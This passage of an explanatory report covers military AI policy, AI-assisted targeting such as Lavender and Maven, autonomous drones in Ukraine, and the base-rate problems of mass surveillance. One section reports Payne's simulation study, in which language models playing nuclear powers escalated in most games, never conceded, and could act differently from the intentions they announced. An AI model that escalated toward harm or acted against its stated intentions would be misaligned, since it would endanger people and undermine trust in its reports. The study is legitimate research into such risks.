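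Trump's memorandum ordered standard testing methods for national security AI within 120 days and called for a dedicated test range, if Congress provides the money. This suggests that the administration doesn't simply want less testing. The memorandum also required AI systems to be reliable and controllable, which the White House defines as the ability to monitor and correct them. But better methods won't help much unless there are testers with the time and independence to use them.

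Hegseth also wants the military to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. This helps staff who search documents or plan supplies, since an old model may be much worse than a new one. But 30 days is a short time to examine a model that feeds a targeting system. Testers may have to rely heavily on the company's own results, and by the time they finish a longer study, troops may be using a newer model.

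Hegseth also made a cut at the last step, when commanders use the weapon. In 2022 the Pentagon began building a staff of specialists to study how its operations harm civilians and advise commanders on how to avoid it. In March 2025 American newspapers reported plans to close the main offices doing this work. One of them, a centre of expertise on civilian harm, was harder for Hegseth to abolish because Congress had written it into law.

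### The money and the Autonomous Warfare Command

For the 2026 fiscal year, the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomy, the first time it gave the field its own budget category. Most of that was for aerial drones. Like the AI research that Scharre counted, autonomy was a small part of the budget, at a little over 1% of a defence request of about $1 trillion.

On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star officer and have some of the powers of a separate service. The official reason is that the Pentagon buys equipment too slowly to keep up with technology, according to *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026). Each service will also set up its own branch of the command, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’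 of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026).

*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes the timetable set by an internal memo of 30 November. Officials should consult Congress about procurement powers by the end of December and send Trump a candidate for commander by 7 January 2027. The command should begin operating by 1 October 2027. A new combatant command needs authorisation from Congress, but under the memo, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if no legislation comes. Congress may well agree, since the Senate committee had already proposed a similar command in its draft. Still, the fallback shows that the Pentagon's leaders would rather start with delegated powers than wait for a law.

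A command that both buys and uses drones can fix a bad design faster, because users' complaints don't have to pass through several departments. US Special Operations Command has worked this way for decades. The drawback is weaker outside scrutiny. Bot Mutiny's *Hegseth's Pentagon plans Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) relays that former defence officials and contracting experts told The Intercept they expect waste and abuse, and that The Intercept described the command's buying powers as an obstacle to oversight.

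### China's "intelligentized" warfare

China's armed forces are pursuing "intelligentized" warfare, in which AI helps to run everything from sensors and logistics to command decisions and weapons. Xi Jinping called for faster progress towards it in 2017, and the government's 2019 defence white paper described war as moving in that direction. Chinese strategists developed the idea years before Hegseth's strategy, while closely watching American plans to use autonomy against larger forces.

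Beijing draws civilian companies and universities into this work under a policy called military-civil fusion. Published procurement notices show that the armed forces buy AI from private firms as well as from state arms makers. In early 2025, for instance, the state-owned arms maker Norinco unveiled a combat vehicle that uses models from DeepSeek, a private company. *AI Policies for Defense and Security* (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) also describes military engineers who train AI to coordinate swarms of drones and four-legged "robot wolves". A military-funded team claimed that its system designs a warship's electrics with 100% accuracy.

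We can learn little from an unveiling or a laboratory result about what Chinese units can use. Grantland and colleagues quote a 2020 Brookings study that found it impossible to judge with high confidence how mature these weapons were, or whether China had fielded them. China has advanced a good deal since then, but its forces still haven't tested these systems in a major war. Outsiders also can't see the Chinese equivalent of the table above, because China publishes no counterpart to Directive 3000.09 showing which official must approve an autonomous weapon, and no legislature argues in public over the test budget. Rivals who can't see a country's checks may assume it has none.

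In November 2024, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. At the UN, China has supported a ban on autonomous weapons, but it defines them so narrowly that most of what armies want to build would remain legal. For example, a weapon would be banned only if nobody could stop it once it was running.

Chips are the clearest case of China responding to an American action. US export controls have forced Chinese defence firms and agencies to use older technology, and China is building up its own chip industry, aiming to make 70% of its semiconductor supply chain domestic by 2028. Grantland and colleagues call the bottleneck "clearly transient", but Wang estimates that it will last at least another decade.

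### Russia, Ukraine and the countries that follow

In a war, the seven steps can be reduced to a conversation between a soldier and a programmer. Russia has concentrated on software for particular jobs instead of one large command network. Grantland and colleagues describe three tools. Glaz takes exact coordinates from drone video, Groza calculates range and aim for artillery, and ZOV Maps shows units their own location. By 2025 Russia was also collecting data on a large scale: video, flight data, strike results and records of how individual drone operators performed. Russian officials have admitted that Russia is one and a half to two years behind Ukraine.

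Ukraine made its drone forces a separate branch of the military in 2024, two years before Hegseth announced his command. Its government also rewards units for confirmed hits with points they can spend on equipment, so a drone that works in combat finds buyers within weeks. This system is an effective test of whether a drone hits its target under jamming, but a poor test of whether the target was a civilian, because units earn points from a video of the hit. An estimated 70 to 80% of casualties in the war involve drones, which very likely explains why both armies accept such a test.

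European governments are responding both to rivalry with Russia and China and to their dependence on foreign AI suppliers, which are mostly American. France's armed forces ministry argued in 2019 that without AI it would miss a turning point and lose its operational advantage. It created a defence AI agency in 2024, plans to spend €2 billion by 2030, and has signed an agreement with the French company Mistral for models and software. Bego (2026), in *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, finds that many governments now regard dependence on foreign AI suppliers as a danger in itself.

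India set up a defence AI council and a project agency in 2019. It borders two armed rivals, China and Pakistan, and both India and Pakistan used drones heavily in their brief conflict in May 2025. The military systems its neighbours can deploy matter more to a country in this position than which superpower has the best language model.

### How much does rivalry explain?

American officials often invoke rivals but rarely cite anything specific a rival has done. In his January strategy, Hegseth calls military AI an "arms race" but names no country and asserts that the United States is already ahead. In his June memorandum, Trump refers to competitors who deploy AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties", but he also blames "undue bureaucracy" under earlier presidents. Both documents have classified annexes, which may be more specific.

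American targeting doctrine shows a more direct link between competition and military rules, if the reports are right. Sputnik's *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026), a Chinese-language article from a Russian state outlet, relays Western press reports about a revised Pentagon text. According to those reports, current rules still have humans initiate an action, but the pace of future war and adversaries' success with AI may require fully autonomous systems. Sputnik has an obvious interest in such a story. It also quotes a spokesperson for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who attributes the revision to years of study.

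Competition with China alone didn't determine US rules on national security AI, because the rules changed between Biden and Trump while the main rival stayed the same. Grantland and colleagues find that this competition was behind both presidents' policies. Biden ordered more testing and risk assessment, but Trump replaced Biden's memorandum on national security AI with one that Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes as a shift from "cautious governance first to speed of adoption first".

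Chinese models had come closer to American ones in the meantime, so a defender of the new policy could say the threat had grown. That might justify faster contracts and newer models, but it doesn't explain why the Pentagon moved against its civilian-harm offices, which never kept engineers from building better drones. Hegseth's wider campaign for a more "lethal" military explains those cuts better than anything China did. Pentagon officials have also given a domestic reason for the AI drive. Annett and Giordano report in *Artificial intelligence and a reconfiguration of military power* that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, thinks the department has long used too little AI.

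Industry stands to gain from the new rules, though companies don't all want the same ones. Bego reports that private investment in defence passed $48 billion in 2025, with large sums going to AI and drone companies, and those investors need governments to buy quickly. According to Bot Mutiny, Hegseth launched a 120-day study of future warfare alongside the new command, under Elon Musk, the politician Newt Gingrich and Palmer Luckey. Luckey founded Anduril, which sells autonomous weapons. Their roles are evidence that industry has access to policymakers, but don't show that companies wrote the policy. The Pentagon imposed "any lawful use" over the objections of Anthropic, one of its main AI suppliers.

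Armies are interested in cheap drones mainly because they need them on the battlefield. Bego says Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 was a major cause of the investment boom, and armies everywhere could watch the results on video. Rivalry with China is another reason to buy such drones in very large numbers. The choice of which safeguards to drop depends more on who won the 2024 American election than on battlefield need or rivalry with China.

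Chinese institutions have little reason to care whether an American reform began as a quarrel with Biden's officials or out of fear of China. Within three weeks of Trump's June memorandum, Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) described it as an instruction to the American military and intelligence agencies to speed up. The two kinds of reform can look the same from Shanghai and can prompt the same response.

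### The case for speed

Slow approval of weapons can also kill people. If an enemy changes its drones every few weeks, a defence that takes two years to approve will arrive too late to protect the soldiers who needed it. Hegseth has ordered faster approval of weapons that shoot down drones, and a spokesperson for the responsible task force said that it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*).

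Fielding weapons quickly may also prevent a war. If an invader can stop a $20,000 drone only with a $1 million missile, a defender with tens of thousands of drones can exhaust the invader's missiles at a tolerable cost, and an invader who expects this may not attack. Planners call this "winning the cost exchange", a phrase that also appears in the new command's mission. But the drones deter only if the defender has large numbers of them before the invader decides. The argument is strong for a country that is defending territory, and weaker for one that could use the same drones to attack, because its neighbours will then want their own.

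Machines can also take over some of the work that gets soldiers killed, such as scouting a street or carrying ammunition under fire. Governments owe their troops that protection if they can provide it. But leaders who expect few casualties on their own side may become more willing to start a fight.

Trump's memorandum also claims that AI can "enable precise operations that minimize harm to civilians". This is plausible, because software that recognises a school may stop an attack that a tired analyst would have approved, and a more accurate weapon can carry a smaller charge. But a commander can use the time that AI saves either to examine each target for longer or to strike more targets, and only the first clearly helps civilians. To find out which is happening, the Pentagon would need investigators to compare what the software predicted with who died. It has been cutting the staff who do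 that work, which makes it less able to show that AI protects civilians.

The case for speed is strongest for defences against drones, because the target is a machine and a delay can lead to deaths within days. Directive 3000.09 was fairly permissive about these defences even before its 2023 revision. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published before that revision, described an army colonel in charge of developing counter-drone technology who believed that Pentagon policy forbade him to use autonomy. The uses he had in mind were legal under the directive and exempt from its senior review, so he could have gone ahead without a waiver.

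## From data to a strike: AI in targeting and autonomous weapons

Software that defends a base against drones has to recognise a machine in the sky, but software that helps an army attack people has to work out who they are, often from phone records and video that prove very little on their own. Mistakes can happen long before anyone fires. Armies use different names for the steps leading to a strike, but the steps run in roughly this order.

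| Step | What the software does | How a mistake gets in or gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Gathers drone video, satellite images, phone locations and intercepted calls | The owner of a phone has given it to someone else |
| Fusion | Matches records from many sources to one person, vehicle or place | Two people's records end up under one name |
| Detection or scoring | Finds objects in images, or rates how closely a person's data resemble a known fighter's | An ambulance driver's movements look like a courier's |
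| Nomination | Ranks candidates and attaches a location | A high rank hides thin evidence |
| Human approval | Summarises the case for the officer who decides | The officer sees the conclusion but not the raw material |
| Strike | Tracks the target and guides the weapon; in an autonomous weapon, also selects the target | The target has left, or a family has come home |
| Damage assessment | Compares images from before and after | Assessors count a dead man as a fighter because he was on the list |

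Suppose a fighter gives his old phone to a cousin. An intelligence agency still lists the number under the fighter's name, so the fusion software adds the cousin's movements to the fighter's file. The scoring software correctly finds that the file looks like a fighter's. The approving officer sees a name, a high score and an address, and approves a strike that hits the cousin's house, even though every program worked as designed. If the assessors then record a dead fighter, the mistake won't appear in the statistics and may help to train the next version of the software.

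Small errors also compound from one step to the next. Suppose the phone belongs to the named person 95% of the time, the score is right 90% of the time, and the location is right 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, all three judgments are right in 81% of cases, so nearly one strike in five would go wrong.

A later step can catch an earlier mistake only if it brings in new evidence. An analyst who listens to a recent call may notice that the voice belongs to the wrong person, but one who only rereads the combined file will probably miss the mistake.

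Detections are also easier for a person to check than scores. When software finds a tank in a photograph, an officer can look at the same photograph and disagree. Membership of an armed group isn't visible in a photograph, so an officer who doubts a score has to go back through the intelligence behind it.

### Lavender in Gaza

The best-known scoring system is Lavender, which the Israeli military used in the war in Gaza that followed the Hamas attack of October 2023. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024) is based on the accounts of six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting during the war. They said that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that in the early weeks officers could act on its lists without examining the underlying intelligence. The army did this knowing the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. One source normally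 spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, only to check that it was a man. Another program, "Where's Daddy?", tracked the marked people so that the army could bomb them at home, usually at night and with their families there.

Fortune (2024), which relayed the claims without verifying them, describes a score from 1 to 100 for each person. Using such a score requires someone to choose a cut-off. A commander who runs short of targets can lower the cut-off and get thousands more names the same day, most of them supported by weaker evidence than the names already on the list.

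The military disputed much of this. The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024) prints its full reply, in which it calls Lavender "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources". The military denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It said the database is not a list of people eligible for attack, that analysts must examine each target independently, and that commanders assess the expected civilian harm for each strike. It rejected outright the claim that it had any policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes.

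The two accounts agree that a tool combined intelligence about individuals and that analysts were supposed to check its output. They contradict each other on whether the tool predicted membership. Both could be true about the checking, because officers can ignore an army's rules. The military's reply describes its directives but gives no figures on how long reviews took or how many names the analysts rejected.

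Some of the background makes it harder to accept the denial that any prediction was involved. Abraham reports that the commander of Israel's main signals intelligence unit published a book under a pen name in 2021, calling for a machine that could generate thousands of targets and complaining of a "human bottleneck" in approving them. The Conversation contrasts the denial with an official's reference in 2021 to a first "AI war". But the book describes a machine its author wanted, so it is poor evidence of how a particular machine worked two years later.

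The well-known claim about review times rests only on one officer's description of personal practice, and no one has published an average for the army. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite a Washington Post investigation and think the early reports of decisions within seconds were probably incorrect. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders had decided to accept. If so, whoever set the cut-off bears more responsibility than a hurried reviewer. Retelling has also made the evidence sound firmer than it is. Gault (2026), in *AI Is Already 'Amplifying the Destruction' of War*, writes that the Israeli military itself told journalists it had not thoroughly vetted the lists, but that account came from Abraham's anonymous officers.

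*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that outsiders can't settle the matter without access to the systems, but concludes that the military used these tools more for speed than for accuracy. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four Israeli digital tools and found that they used faulty data and inexact approximations. The researchers Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak go further in the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026) and argue that Lavender violates the law of war. Their case is strong if the officers' account is right, because confirming that a target is a man is not enough verification when the army knows that one name in ten is wrong.

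### What twenty seconds buys

If 10% of 37,000 names are wrong, the list contains 3,700 people who should not be on it. Nobody has published how many people on the list the army attacked, so this doesn't show that it killed 3,700 people by mistake. The 3,700 figure also leaves out relatives and neighbours who died in strikes on people the list identified correctly.

A system can produce this many wrong names and still look very accurate. Gaza had roughly a million adults. If the system wrongly marked 3,700 of them, it misclassified fewer than 0.4% of the adults who weren't militants, and a developer could truthfully advertise that it cleared more than 99% of them. When a system screens a whole population for a small group, the useful figure is the percentage of marked people who were marked wrongly.

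The reviewers' workload depends on how long they spend on each name.

| Time per name | Reviewer-hours for 37,000 names | Time for 50 reviewers working 8 hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 | Half a day |
| 2 minutes | 1,233 | 3 days |
| 20 minutes | 12,333 | 31 days |

Lengthening each review from 20 seconds to 20 minutes would therefore take about 12,100 more hours in total. If the longer review caught half of the wrong names, it would remove 1,850 people from the list, and each removal would take about six and a half hours of an analyst's time. If it caught only a tenth, each removal would take about 33 hours, less than a working week.

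An army at war may not have 50 spare analysts who read Arabic and know the intelligence. But the delay would have been short compared with the length of the campaign. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, a fiercely critical essay in the magazine that published Abraham's investigation, cites the army's own statement that it had attacked 15,000 targets by the 35th day of the war. Fifty reviewers could have spent 20 minutes on every name in about 35 days. If reviews really were as short as Abraham's source said, the army lacked time largely because of how many reviewers it assigned and how fast it chose to strike.

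### Will the reviewer disagree?

More time helps only if reviewers are willing to overrule the software. Automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its accuracy justifies, can lead them to follow a wrong recommendation or fail to act because the system raised no alarm. The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is rejecting good advice because it came from a machine.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested both with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had either seven or ten seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft in each of ten rounds. In most rounds they then received advice, which was randomly right or wrong, and could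 change their answer. The advice came from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, which the instructions described as either extensively tested or still in testing. A control condition included no advice.

Participants changed their answer 23% of the time, more often in the harder rounds and less often if they had done well during practice. Switching also varied with their knowledge and experience of AI. When the advice came from an algorithm, the estimated chance of switching was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this with the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are the most overconfident. On this evidence, an army that gives its analysts a one-day introduction to AI could increase their trust in it without improving their judgment.

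Switching answers can be the right choice, however, because good advice corrects mistakes. A follow-up by Kahn and colleagues distinguished switching from error. They gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier experiment. In easier rounds where the AI was wrong, cadets had an estimated 8.3% chance of following it, compared with 18.2% for the public. Cadets were also more likely to change their answer when the adviser was well tested, whether it was human or machine. But they rejected correct AI advice about as often as the public did, in roughly 44% of trials.

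This is encouraging evidence that training helps, but it has limits. The cadets had already done better than the public during practice, 77% correct against 52%, although the difference in automation bias held after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for this. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. Nobody was tired, under fire or answerable for a death. Laurent Gisel, a legal expert at the Red Cross whom Gault interviewed, says that people trust machines most when they are tired, stressed and in a hurry, as soldiers in combat often are.

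Participants in both experiments also made their own judgement before they saw the advice, whereas an officer who receives a list of suspected militants sees the software's answer first and has to find a reason to disagree with it. Armies could copy the experiments by having an analyst judge some files without seeing the software's score, which would also show how often the analyst and the software disagree.

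Better software doesn't necessarily solve this. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Suppose a system is wrong 10% of the time and a reviewer catches 60% of its errors, so errors get through in 4% of cases. If the system improves to being wrong 5% of the time, but the reviewer relaxes and catches only 10% of the errors, they get through in 4.5% of cases. A large enough improvement in the system would still reduce the errors that get through.

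### Maven and the war with Iran

The Maven Smart System is the main American counterpart, although published accounts mostly describe its use to identify places and equipment rather than to score individuals. It combines data from many sensors and uses computer vision to help staff identify targets. Kahn and colleagues report that 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to match the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

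According to a Bloomberg report, US Central Command used Maven extensively in the 2026 war with Iran. Commanders received information within minutes that had once taken hours or days, and the United States struck thousands of targets in a short period.

Späth reports a thousand targets in a day, or one every 86 seconds. Many people can work at once, so we can't infer much from the pace alone about how carefully they checked the targets. Spending 20 minutes on each would take 333 hours, which is 14 people working around the clock or a cell of 20 working nearly 17 hours each. Many of the targets were probably fixed military sites that American planners had studied for years, which need less work on the day than a stranger's phone. To judge how careful the review was, we would need to know the number of reviewers, the age of the files and the share of nominations that people turned down.

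The role of Claude, which Späth describes as part of the system, is just as hard to judge from outside. "Maven used Claude" would be true whether the model summarised reports for a planner or ranked buildings for attack, which are very different tasks. Even summarising carries some risk. Kahn and colleagues note that AI errors at present tend to be plausible falsehoods, not obvious breakdowns. An officer may not notice that a fluent summary leaves out the one report that says a building is now a clinic.

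### When speed escalates a crisis

Fast targeting is also dangerous between states that are not yet at war. If each side can find and destroy the other's missiles within hours, each has a reason to fire its own before losing them, and less time to check whether a warning is real.

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, refused to report a confirmed attack because he reasoned that a real first strike would involve hundreds or thousands of missiles (Malvisi, 2026, *As AI enters warfare, who is responsible when machines get it wrong?*). He was right because he took the time to apply knowledge that wasn't built into the system.

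Kenneth Payne of King's College London has tested how language models behave in a nuclear crisis. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes a simulation in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash faced each other as leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn, both sides moved at the same time. Each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each model played each rival six times and a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

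At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% of the games reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. No model chose any of the eight options for concession or surrender. When one side took nuclear action, the other backed down only 25% of the time. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lower level, but a rule simulating accidents raised it to the maximum.

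Deadlines had the most striking effect. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Deadlines also raised its win rate from 0% to 75%. Someone who had tested it only in open-ended games would have thought it too cautious.

The rates of nuclear use are weak evidence about real crises. Under Payne's rules, the side that chose the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a side that gained enough territory won. The models lost forces in the fighting, but the rules included no penalty for civilian deaths. A player trying to win such a game has good reason to escalate. The sample was also small, at 21 games, as Payne acknowledges, and the companies have since released newer models.

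The deadline result concerns desperation more than haste, because a deadline in these games meant that the side losing on the final turn lost for good, not that the models had less time to think. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenarios. The accident rule is closer to the problem of speed. Between 5 and 15% of the time, it made a nuclear-level action more extreme than the model had chosen, and the opponent saw only the resulting action. In one game, GPT-5.2 described its strike as "strictly limited to military targets" on the same turn that the accident rule turned it into all-out war.

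Comparing language models with people reveals more about the models' advice. Payne cites a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Payne writes that nobody proposes to let a language model launch nuclear weapons, but he expects such systems to help select targets and assess escalation. Staff who ask a model for options during an ultimatum would do well to ask again without the deadline and compare the answers.

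### Drones that chose their own targets

In Ukraine, some weapons now strike without a human reviewing the target. The first deaths attributed to fully autonomous drones probably occurred near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, in 2024, but were not reported until 2026. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a swarm of ten drones that killed at least two combatants. The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". He said that people had selected the area and AI identified the targets within it.

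A manufacturer has an interest in making such a claim, and an outsider can't easily confirm from a damaged field what a drone's software recognised. Ars Technica, which Castellanos-Jankiewicz cites, described the event as a one-time test. If so, it was an exception to Ukraine's policy of human confirmation and doesn't prove that Ukraine had abandoned the policy. But it does show that the policy allowed exceptions two years before the public heard of one.

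The second case involves civilians. In July 2026 a Russian drone hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in southern Ukraine, and killed three people, one of them a 19-year-old student. According to Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* (2026), which relies on New York Times reporting, investigators searching the wreckage found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a commercial chip suited to computer vision. The drone had no components for remote piloting.

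Accounts differ on what the drone's operators had decided. Help Net Security writes that they sent it towards the area and its AI reportedly selected the object to attack. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that they had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station, but it failed to clear a building and exploded near sheltering civilians. If the operators chose the specific tanks, the drone was closer to a guided missile with a camera. If they gave it only a type of target and an area, it was an autonomous weapon in the sense used here.

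On the second account, the three people may have died because the drone's navigation failed, not because its software identified them as a target. That hardly excuses the weapon, since a pilot with a video link might have seen the building or the people and turned away, and this drone had no pilot. But a ban on software that selects people as targets would not have covered a drone looking for propane tanks.

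### When a person "in the loop" has control

Officials often answer concerns about these systems by saying that a human remains "in the loop". The phrase means only that someone has a part in the process. In this report, human control requires that person to have enough knowledge, time and authority to judge and stop a particular use of force, and an officer who lacks any one of these does not have control.

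Abraham's source, who had 20 seconds, could refuse a strike but had too little time and knowledge to find a reason to. An analyst with 20 minutes and the raw intercepts may have enough knowledge, but has no control if a superior expects a quota of approvals. Petrov had the knowledge and a few minutes to act on it, but he had to break protocol to do so.

Commanders can also exercise control above the level of the individual strike. A commander who sets Lavender's cut-off, or decides that a junior militant justifies bombing an occupied home, has a great deal of control over how many people die. Kahn and colleagues also warn that an organisation may, through its procedures, instruct staff to trust an algorithm more than it deserves. In that case, training reviewers better won't help much, because they are following the army's instructions. A record of who set the cut-off, and on what evidence,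 would then be more informative than a signature on each strike.

People have to control an autonomous drone before launch, by setting limits on its search. Whether this is enough depends heavily on the place. An operator who sends a drone for 15 minutes over a stretch of front line that civilians left long ago may know enough to answer for whatever it hits. An operator who sends the same software over a city petrol station is less likely to, because a customer can arrive after the launch. The longer the flight and the busier the area, the less the operator can know at launch about whom the drone will kill.

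Castellanos-Jankiewicz thinks control is an illusion once jamming cuts the link. International criminal law requires intent, so he thinks a court is unlikely to convict a commander whose drone kills unforeseeably while nobody is watching. *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro, 2026) describes a similar gap in accountability, and a "moral buffer" between people and the deaths they help to cause. Others answer that whoever deploys a weapon remains responsible for the consequences and for the precautions taken beforehand.

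The second view is more persuasive when the danger is easy to foresee. Anyone who targets a petrol station in an inhabited city with an explosive drone they cannot recall can expect people to be there, and the software's part in the final seconds changes little. Proving a case is harder, because a drone that flies without a link sends back no video and investigators may never learn what its sensors detected. A requirement to store sensor data would help only if the data survived the explosion.

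### Can AI reduce civilian harm?

People make deadly mistakes in war without AI. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. A rule that people must always be free to overrule the machine would not have prevented the shootdown.

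Trump's memorandum promises more precise operations. Software also doesn't panic or want revenge, and it can compare more information than any staff officer. Help Net Security calls for firm limits but expects responsible governments to hit military targets more precisely with autonomous weapons. RUSI accepts that AI could refine targeting.

Faults in automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents with American Patriot missile batteries that killed three people in 2003. Horowitz and Kahn also blame an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. Together with the Vincennes case, these accidents suggest that crews should not always trust either the machine or their own judgment, and that they need to know when each tends to fail.

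Even if AI makes each strike more precise, civilian deaths also depend on the number of strikes. Israel attacked 15,000 targets in 35 days, more than twice as many as in the whole 51-day war of 2014, so the daily pace was about three times as high. To keep the daily toll the same, each strike would have had to kill about two-thirds fewer civilians. Ben Daniel cites an earlier Haaretz investigation which found that as bombs became more accurate, deaths among people who weren't the intended targets increased, because precision became an argument for using force more often.

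AI was not the only reason for the pace of strikes in Gaza, and may not have been the main one. Ben Daniel recounts the Israeli newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth's later report of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. The chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, said the air force had struck 1,500 targets, and Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it had not struck 5,000. Halevi replied that the army didn't have 5,000 approved targets. "I don't care about targets," Netanyahu said, and told him to bring down buildings.

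Ben Daniel concludes that Israel could not have killed on this scale without AI, but the exchange supports a narrower claim, that AI can remove a practical limit on strikes. A prime minister who doesn't care about targets can order an air force to flatten a district without any software, as air forces did in the Second World War. But Halevi had given the lack of approved targets as a reason for not striking more, and that shortage briefly held the strikes back. This limit was unplanned and existed only because people took time to find and approve targets. A system that supplies thousands of names removes it, however accurate the names are. An army that wants AI to spare civilians would therefore have to set a deliberate limit, such as a minimum review time or a cap on how many strikes each reviewer may approve in a day.

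## From data to control: how governments use AI for surveillance

A shortage of people to review information has limited both surveillance and air strikes. Recorded phone calls, for example, were of little use until somebody listened to them. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time staff in 1989 for a population of about 16 million. At that ratio, China would need nearly eight million staff.

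AI has made surveillance cheaper. Software can search hours of video for one face, transcribe calls, or pull an address out of a scanned warrant. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2018 contract in which a city police department in Heilongjiang, a province in north-eastern China, ordered a facial-recognition system that would cover at least 30 million people, close to the province's whole population. Even a local police force can now afford mass surveillance, meaning the collection or analysis of data on large numbers of people whom nobody individually suspects.

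### From a record to an arrest

Agencies collect data, link it to a person, search or score the result, and send someone to act on it. Cameras and phones supply much of the data, and people hand over more when they register a car or claim benefits. Agencies also buy records from data brokers, which gather and sell personal information. *ICE to Pay LexisNexis Millions for Data to Feed to Palantir* (Cox, 2026) covers one such purchase by US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports immigrants. Palantir, whose software would receive the records, also builds the Maven targeting system.

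Linking records is easy when each one carries a national identity number. Without one, software has to estimate which records match by comparing names, birth dates and addresses. This can cause the same mix-ups as in targeting files.

Police can search for someone they already want, such as a murder suspect whose face they look for in railway station footage, or they can score everyone and pick out the people whose data look suspicious. Both methods can use the same cameras and database, but scoring produces far more mistakes, as explained below. Officers then act on the results by stopping a car, knocking on a door or turning someone back at a checkpoint.

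AI saves the most time in the middle of this process. *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing*, an entry in the AI inventory of ICE's parent department, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), describes a language model that summarises tips from the public before staff read them in detail. According to Latin Post's *ICE Agents Now Have Access to Data on 20 Million People* (2026), a senior ICE official said investigative work that once took hours now takes 10 to 15 minutes. If "hours" means two hours, an officer who used to prepare four leads in an eight-hour day can now prepare at least 32.

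### Fifty thousand false alarms

Suppose police scan 50 million people to find 1,000 targets. The software detects 99% of the targets and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It finds 990 targets but also flags about 50,000 other people, so only about 2% of its alerts are right. Lavender's list of names had the same problem.

| False alarm rate | Innocent people flagged | Targets flagged | Share of alerts that are right |
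|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500,000 | 990 | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 50,000 | 990 | 2% |
| 0.01% | 5,000 | 990 | 17% |
| 0.001% | 500 | 990 | 66% |

If a second check used different evidence, was as accurate as the first and made unrelated errors, it would leave 980 targets and about 50 innocent people. Running another photograph through the same software would help much less, because someone who resembles a suspect in one photograph will probably resemble that suspect in another.

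Repeated scanning adds to the problem. If cameras scan everyone once a day and the errors are independent, about 31% of innocent people will set off at least one false alarm within a year. In practice, the errors would fall more often on the same people, so fewer people would ever set off a false alarm, but a few might set one off every week.

Whether a 2% success rate is acceptable depends on what happens to the other 98% of people flagged. If each alert leads to a five-minute passport check, the checks take about 4,250 hours of police time and annoy 50,000 travellers. That may be justified to catch 990 dangerous people, but it would be indefensible to lock up everyone flagged for a week.

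### Xinjiang's Integrated Joint Operations Platform

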